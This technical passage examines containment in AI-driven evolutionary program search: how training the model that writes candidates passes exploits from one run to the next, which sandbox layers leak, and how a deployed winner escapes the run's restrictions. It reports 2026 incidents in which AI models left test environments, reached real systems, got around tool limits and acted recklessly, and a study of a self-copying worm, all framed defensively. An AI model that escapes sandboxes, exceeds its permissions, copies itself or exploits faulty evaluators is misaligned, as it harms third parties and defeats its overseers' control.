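Context swapping removes this advantage. Suppose the learners rotate through copies of the environment after every round, so that each one meets the consequences of somebody else's last move. If a share q of those moves were cooperative, then on average

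a defector earns q − 1/2, and a cooperator earns q − 1.

The defector is now always 1/2 ahead. In the experiments, swapping reduced unwanted cooperation to nearly the level seen without evolution. The exception was a population of 10 learners with selection after every round, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. This may be because the learners rotated in a fixed order, so each always followed the same neighbour. If that neighbour was a copy of itself, a cooperator again benefited from the copy's cooperation.

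Krueger and colleagues tested swapping in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, in which showing an article on a topic always increased the reader's interest in that topic. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate sooner but also changed the readers faster, and swapping did not prevent this. Perhaps all the recommenders changed their readers in similar ways, so each one moved on to readers whom another had already made easier to predict.

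The method also assumes that the copies of the environment do not affect one another and that learners move on before the selector acts. Even when both assumptions hold, the method leaves every change in place and gives it to a different learner. This removes the reward for changing an environment to one's own advantage, but it would be the wrong remedy for a file that copies itself, because each exchange would expose another candidate to the file. A reset is better where possible.

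### Inheritance through the model that writes candidates

Even if a run wipes every disk, earlier candidates can still influence later ones if the run trains its variation operator. In ThetaEvolve, a language model receives 32 parent programs at each step and writes 16 replies to each, for a total of 512 new candidates. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring replies more likely. Farahbakhsh and colleagues name TTT-Discover as another system that updates its model during the search.

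This creates a possible line of inheritance outside the archive. When a candidate scores well, reinforcement learning is designed to make the model more likely to write the same text again. The model could later add that text to an unrelated program, even if neither the prompt nor the archive contains it. This last step is an inference, because ThetaEvolve's experiments did not test whether particular pieces of past candidates reappear this way.

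Wang and colleagues showed that a model's weights can carry some of the benefit of one run into another, even without the archive. They trained a model for 150 steps on packing circles into a square, then used it, without further training, in a new run that began from the original seed program. That run improved faster and reached a better result than one with the untrained model. The trained model also did better on other mathematical problems, where code for packing circles would be of little use, which suggests that it had learned a general skill at improving programs. On the original task, however, the experiment can't separate general skill from remembered code.

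Language models can store a text in their weights and reproduce it. Besides the tiny organisms, Hintze tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It trained a new model on its own output and, at regular intervals, on a fixed genome. After about a billion words and word fragments of training text, most of the genomes that the new model wrote would work, and many were exact copies. Even after two billion, the new model had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over chance on standard tests. A particular text can therefore pass through training better than general ability does. But the genome was an explicit training target, and no candidate in ThetaEvolve is one.

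#### Why deleting the candidates may not be enough

The earlier model of a useless comment can be extended to show what such a channel could do. With one program per prompt, let p again be the share of programs that contain the comment and r the probability that the language model keeps it. Now let u be the probability that the model adds the comment to a program without it. The share among the next candidates is

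p′ = r × p + u × (1 − p),

which settles at u/(1 − r + u). With r = 0.8 and u = 0, the comment disappears, as before. If training raises u to just 0.05, the comment settles at 20% of programs. Deleting every program that contains it would not help for long, because 5% of the next candidates would have it again.

Training is unlikely to raise u much for a comment that does nothing. ThetaEvolve's training method compares the 16 replies to the same prompt, so it doesn't reinforce text that appears in all of them. It can reinforce text that appears in only some of them if those replies happen to score well, but this should roughly average out. It consistently reinforces text that raises the score, including code that exploits a faulty evaluator. If the experimenter repairs the evaluator and empties the archive, the model may keep writing the exploit until further training discourages it.

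ThetaEvolve penalizes programs that match one in its archive, but this offers limited protection. The penalty doesn't apply to an otherwise new program that contains a copied fragment, or to a copy of a program that is no longer in the archive.

Inspecting the training text may not be enough either. Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe after training on tasks they had generated themselves, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual, unlike the sudden change in the customer-service agent. For one model, additional safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

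The surest way to close this channel is not to train the operator, as in AlphaEvolve, but training improves results. With a small model on the circle-packing task, ThetaEvolve averaged 2.35 with training and 2.10 without it, even though the untrained runs had three times as many steps. A compromise that limits inheritance to a single run is to train during the run but restore the original weights before the next one and after any repair to the evaluator.

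An experimenter could also test directly whether text passes from archived programs to new ones through the model's weights. They would add a random string to some of the archived programs, train the model as usual, and then have both the trained and the original model edit programs that lack the string. If only the trained model writes the string, it must have come through the weights. A second string, placed only in high-scoring programs, would show whether training also passes on text that appears in successful programs without contributing to their success.

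## Sandboxing the run

Ray considered Tierra safe because its programs could not run anywhere else. He had invented their instruction set, and no real processor executes it. On any other computer, a Tierran program would just be a list of numbers. The argument depends on four premises:

1. Only the simulator can run the programs' instructions.
2. No instruction can read a file, open a network connection or start a program on the real computer.
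3. The simulator has no bug that would let a program do these things anyway.
4. Nobody sets up the simulator, or a machine that runs the same instructions, where it could do harm.

If the simulator's limits hold, mutation can't break containment however many generations run, because it only rearranges instructions, and no arrangement of them can reach beyond the simulated memory. In the 1990s, Ray proposed a version of Tierra spanning many computers on the internet. Programs could travel between the computers, but they could run only where the owner had installed the simulator.

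Agents that write ordinary code can produce programs, such as Python scripts, that run on almost any computer. These programs can also access files and networks and start new processes unless a sandbox blocks them. But sandboxing doesn't make the code less portable, so if the sandbox has a gap, code that gets through will still work outside.

### What each layer shares with the host

The host is the computer that runs the sandbox. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much a candidate shares with the host, because a flaw in anything they share can become a way out. From weakest to strongest, the usual layers are:

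| Layer | What the candidate has to itself | What it shares with the host | Typical weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter | A reduced set of functions | The process, its memory and the operating system | A permitted function that leads to a forbidden one |
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and the network | The kernel | A kernel flaw, or a host folder left visible |
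| Virtual machine | Its own kernel and simulated hardware | The physical processor and memory, and the software that runs virtual machines | A flaw in that software, or a shared folder |
| Separate machine without a network | All of its hardware | The room, the power supply and anything people carry in or out | A storage device that moves between machines |

A restricted interpreter usually starts with a language that can do almost anything and removes the dangerous parts. AgenticEvolve's evaluator did this by limiting candidates to two mathematical libraries. The designer then has to think of every way to get from the remaining functions to the forbidden ones. Tierra avoided this problem because its language never had any dangerous instructions. WebAssembly, a modern format, is similar because a program can call only the outside functions that the host supplies. This kind of interpreter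 can be safer than a badly configured container.

Containers are popular because they start quickly, but every candidate in one sends its requests to the host's kernel. Linux accepts more than 300 kinds of request, and a flaw in how it handles any of them could let a candidate out. A virtual machine exposes much less of the host and can also start quickly. Amazon designed Firecracker, a small virtual machine for cloud services, to start in about an eighth of a second. For a million candidates, as in FunSearch, starting the virtual machines would take about 35 hours in total, which a run could divide among many machines.

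#### An evolved circuit that picked up radio signals

A separate machine still shares its physical surroundings with other equipment. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment at the University of Sussex that tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The candidates were physical transistor circuits, and the evaluator measured their output. Some scored well without oscillating because they had become radio receivers, which picked up signals from nearby computers using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial and amplified them.

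Nobody had thought to isolate the circuit from the electromagnetic noise in the room. Shielding the board would have blocked the noise, and testing the winning circuits in a different room would have revealed that they relied on it. These circuits did not copy themselves, but their high scores depended on their surroundings.

A program has fewer physical channels than a bare circuit because it can reach the hardware only through the processor's instructions. The main channel left is running time. If the score rewards speed and several candidates share a processor, a candidate can improve its rank by slowing the others, even if each runs in its own virtual machine. Timing candidates one at a time on an otherwise idle machine prevents this.

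### Copying and selection inside the walls

The effect of a sandbox on selection depends on where its walls are. The earlier model can be divided to show this:

w = s + c_in + c_out

Here c_in is the number of copies a candidate makes inside the sandbox, and c_out is the number it makes outside. One sandbox around the whole run makes c_out zero but doesn't change c_in. If type B makes all of its 1.2 copies inside, it still catches up with type A in about 37 generations. A separate sandbox for each candidate makes c_in zero as well, as long as the candidates share nothing they can write to.

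A sandbox can stop a program from copying itself without being selected, but only through the channels the sandbox blocks. It stops programs from passing information to later generations outside the genome only if the run destroys the sandbox after each evaluation. It doesn't stop a program from manipulating its score to get copied, because the score has to leave the sandbox for the selector to use it.

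Selection continues inside a sandbox, because some candidates still leave more descendants than others. Parasites evolved in Tierra within a few million steps, even though its containment was excellent.

A sealed run does not directly select for escape. A copy that leaves is no longer part of the population, so it doesn't help its lineage inside the run. Escape becomes an advantage if something useful comes back into the run, such as the answer to the task or extra computing power. Selection would then favour candidates that use the gap in the sandbox, and some of their descendants might later use it to copy themselves.

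### Configuration failures in 2026

The clearest recent evidence about sandboxes comes from tests of single AI models, where the most common problem was an open connection. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that test environments it had believed to be offline were connected to the internet. In the tests, Claude models had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, models gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in total.

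The sandbox failed because a misconfiguration had left its network connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environments, had noticed. Anthropic concluded that checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also planned stricter checks on its suppliers.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first review had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The review found no other cases as serious as the four.

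An unnamed source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) gave a somewhat different explanation, saying that the sandboxes had internet access to make the tests realistic, but the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Under either explanation, at least one party was wrong about what the sandbox allowed.

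#### What the models had been told

The prompts in all four incidents said that the models had no internet access. This did not block the connection, and it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

Anthropic revised that view in September after further analysis, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of one incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

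This matters for judging the models, but the lesson for sandboxes is the same on both views. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also argues that a model should behave well when other protections fail. An evolved script has no judgement to guide it if the sandbox fails, so a run that evolves scripts depends more on isolation.

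#### Broken walls and deliberate openings

Current frontier models can sometimes leave weak sandboxes, and in July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, reports that a review of recent internal evaluations found no case of a model breaking through the company's sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. The review did find that models had used misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic also introduced a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

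Some openings in a sandbox are intentional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as it usually did then but no longer does by default. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 90% chance of including at least one such case (1 − (34/43)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). An ordinary search for algorithms should have a much lower rate, because in these tests the model was asked to attack a network and its cyber safeguards were switched off.

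In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data, and got around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. Those limits were set inside the tool, and the network behind it was still open. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal, but it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

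An evolutionary run can guard against such mistakes by testing its sandbox from the inside. Before running the first candidate, the trusted program runs a harmless probe in exactly the same environment. The probe tries to reach an outside address, write outside its own folder and leave a process running. The trusted program starts the run only if every attempt fails, and it repeats the test after any change to the set-up. This would catch an open connection, but not a flaw that the probe's author doesn't know about.

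### A self-replication study behind a firewall

Researchers sometimes need to let programs copy themselves. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes an Anthropic study of whether small AI models could install themselves on cheap household devices and spread to others. The main test used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, on a network closed off by a firewall. The researchers planted a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, on one of them. Its task was to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working AI model on each.

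The imitation devices were too small to run the model that directed the worm. As The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains, that model ran on a separate server. This gave the researchers a second means of control, because switching off the server would have left the worm without direction.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The firewall kept the worm from spreading beyond those machines but not between them. A single sandbox around a whole evolutionary run would likewise keep a self-replicating program from getting out, but wouldn't stop it from spreading inside.

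#### What the study showed

The study showed that several parts of the process are possible on cheap hardware. A 9-billion-parameter model got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or 1,000 tokens in about 43 minutes.

Zhou and Freeman did not show a small model completing the whole replication cycle. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Models with up to 30 billion parameters managed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

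The worm also didn't have to break into the target machines, because they required no login. Zhou and Freeman therefore treat their success rate as an upper bound. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports a broader objection from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux. He points out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, which were explicitly told to spread, and he denies that the study showed self-replication at all. That goes somewhat too far, since the worm did copy itself and set up working models on new machines. But the model that made the decisions stayed on its server, so the system as a whole did not replicate.

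The copying was not emergent either, because the researchers asked for it and no selection favoured it. The experiment is still relevant to evolutionary runs because the small models could leave notes for later copies. According to Nolan, the first generation succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time, and the best of the later generations, which had notes to read, reached 84%. The notes are execution state, and a firewall around the whole network would not stop one copy from passing them to the next.

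### Openings that a run needs

No useful run can be completely sealed, because agents usually need a language model that runs elsewhere, the selector needs scores, and the experimenter eventually wants to use the winner.

#### Access to a language model

The safest way to give a candidate access to a language model is through a relay outside the sandbox. The candidate sends its prompt to the relay, which adds the secret key, forwards the request to one fixed address, records it and returns the reply. The candidate has no other connection and never sees the key. The relay can also limit how many model calls the candidate makes.

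The relay must also restrict what the model's provider does. Many providers let a model search the web or run code on their servers. If the relay permits these features, the candidate has indirect internet access even though its sandbox connects to only one address. The relay should reject any request that turns these features on, because a rule against them in the prompt would be as weak as the statements in the July incidents.

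A cap on outgoing data can keep large models from leaving the sandbox. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 that Saxton installed takes up 768 MB, so copying it out under a cap of 1 MB an hour would take 32 days. A model with 26 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter, takes up about 13 GB and would take about 18 months to copy. But the cap offers no protection against small programs. The simplest ancestor in Hintze's experiments was 1,791 bytes long and could be copied out in under seven seconds.

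#### Returned scores

The score is a much narrower channel out of the sandbox. If the evaluator runs separately from the candidate, only a number has to reach the selector, and the trusted program can reject anything else. But if the score rewards persistence, the selector will favor candidates that persist even when the sandbox works correctly.

#### The winner

The largest gap in the sandbox's protection comes at the end, when somebody takes the winning candidate out and uses it. AlphaEvolve, for example, found a scheduling rule that Google then used in its data centres. Once a candidate is out, none of the run's restrictions apply to it unless the user puts them back.

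The evaluation may also reveal little about how the winner behaves elsewhere. A program that tries to contact another computer only when it detects a network will appear harmless in a sandbox without one. The Z80 programs that copied themselves only outside the test relied on an equally simple difference. Before release, the experimenter can run the winner in a second sandbox that imitates the place where it will be used, with a fake network that records every attempt to connect. This test fails if the winner can detect the imitation, so a person should also read the code if it is short enough.

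Some runs can avoid the problem by releasing only the winning program's output. If the task is to pack circles into a square, the useful result is a list of the circles' positions and sizes. The experimenter can check the list with a separate program and delete the code that produced it. This restores Ray's first premise, because the list contains no code that another computer could run.

If the winner has to be a program, it can keep most of its restrictions when it is used. A scheduling rule, for example, needs the list of jobs and the state of the machines, and it returns a decision. It doesn't need to open files, start processes or contact other computers, so the system that calls it can keep blocking all of these.
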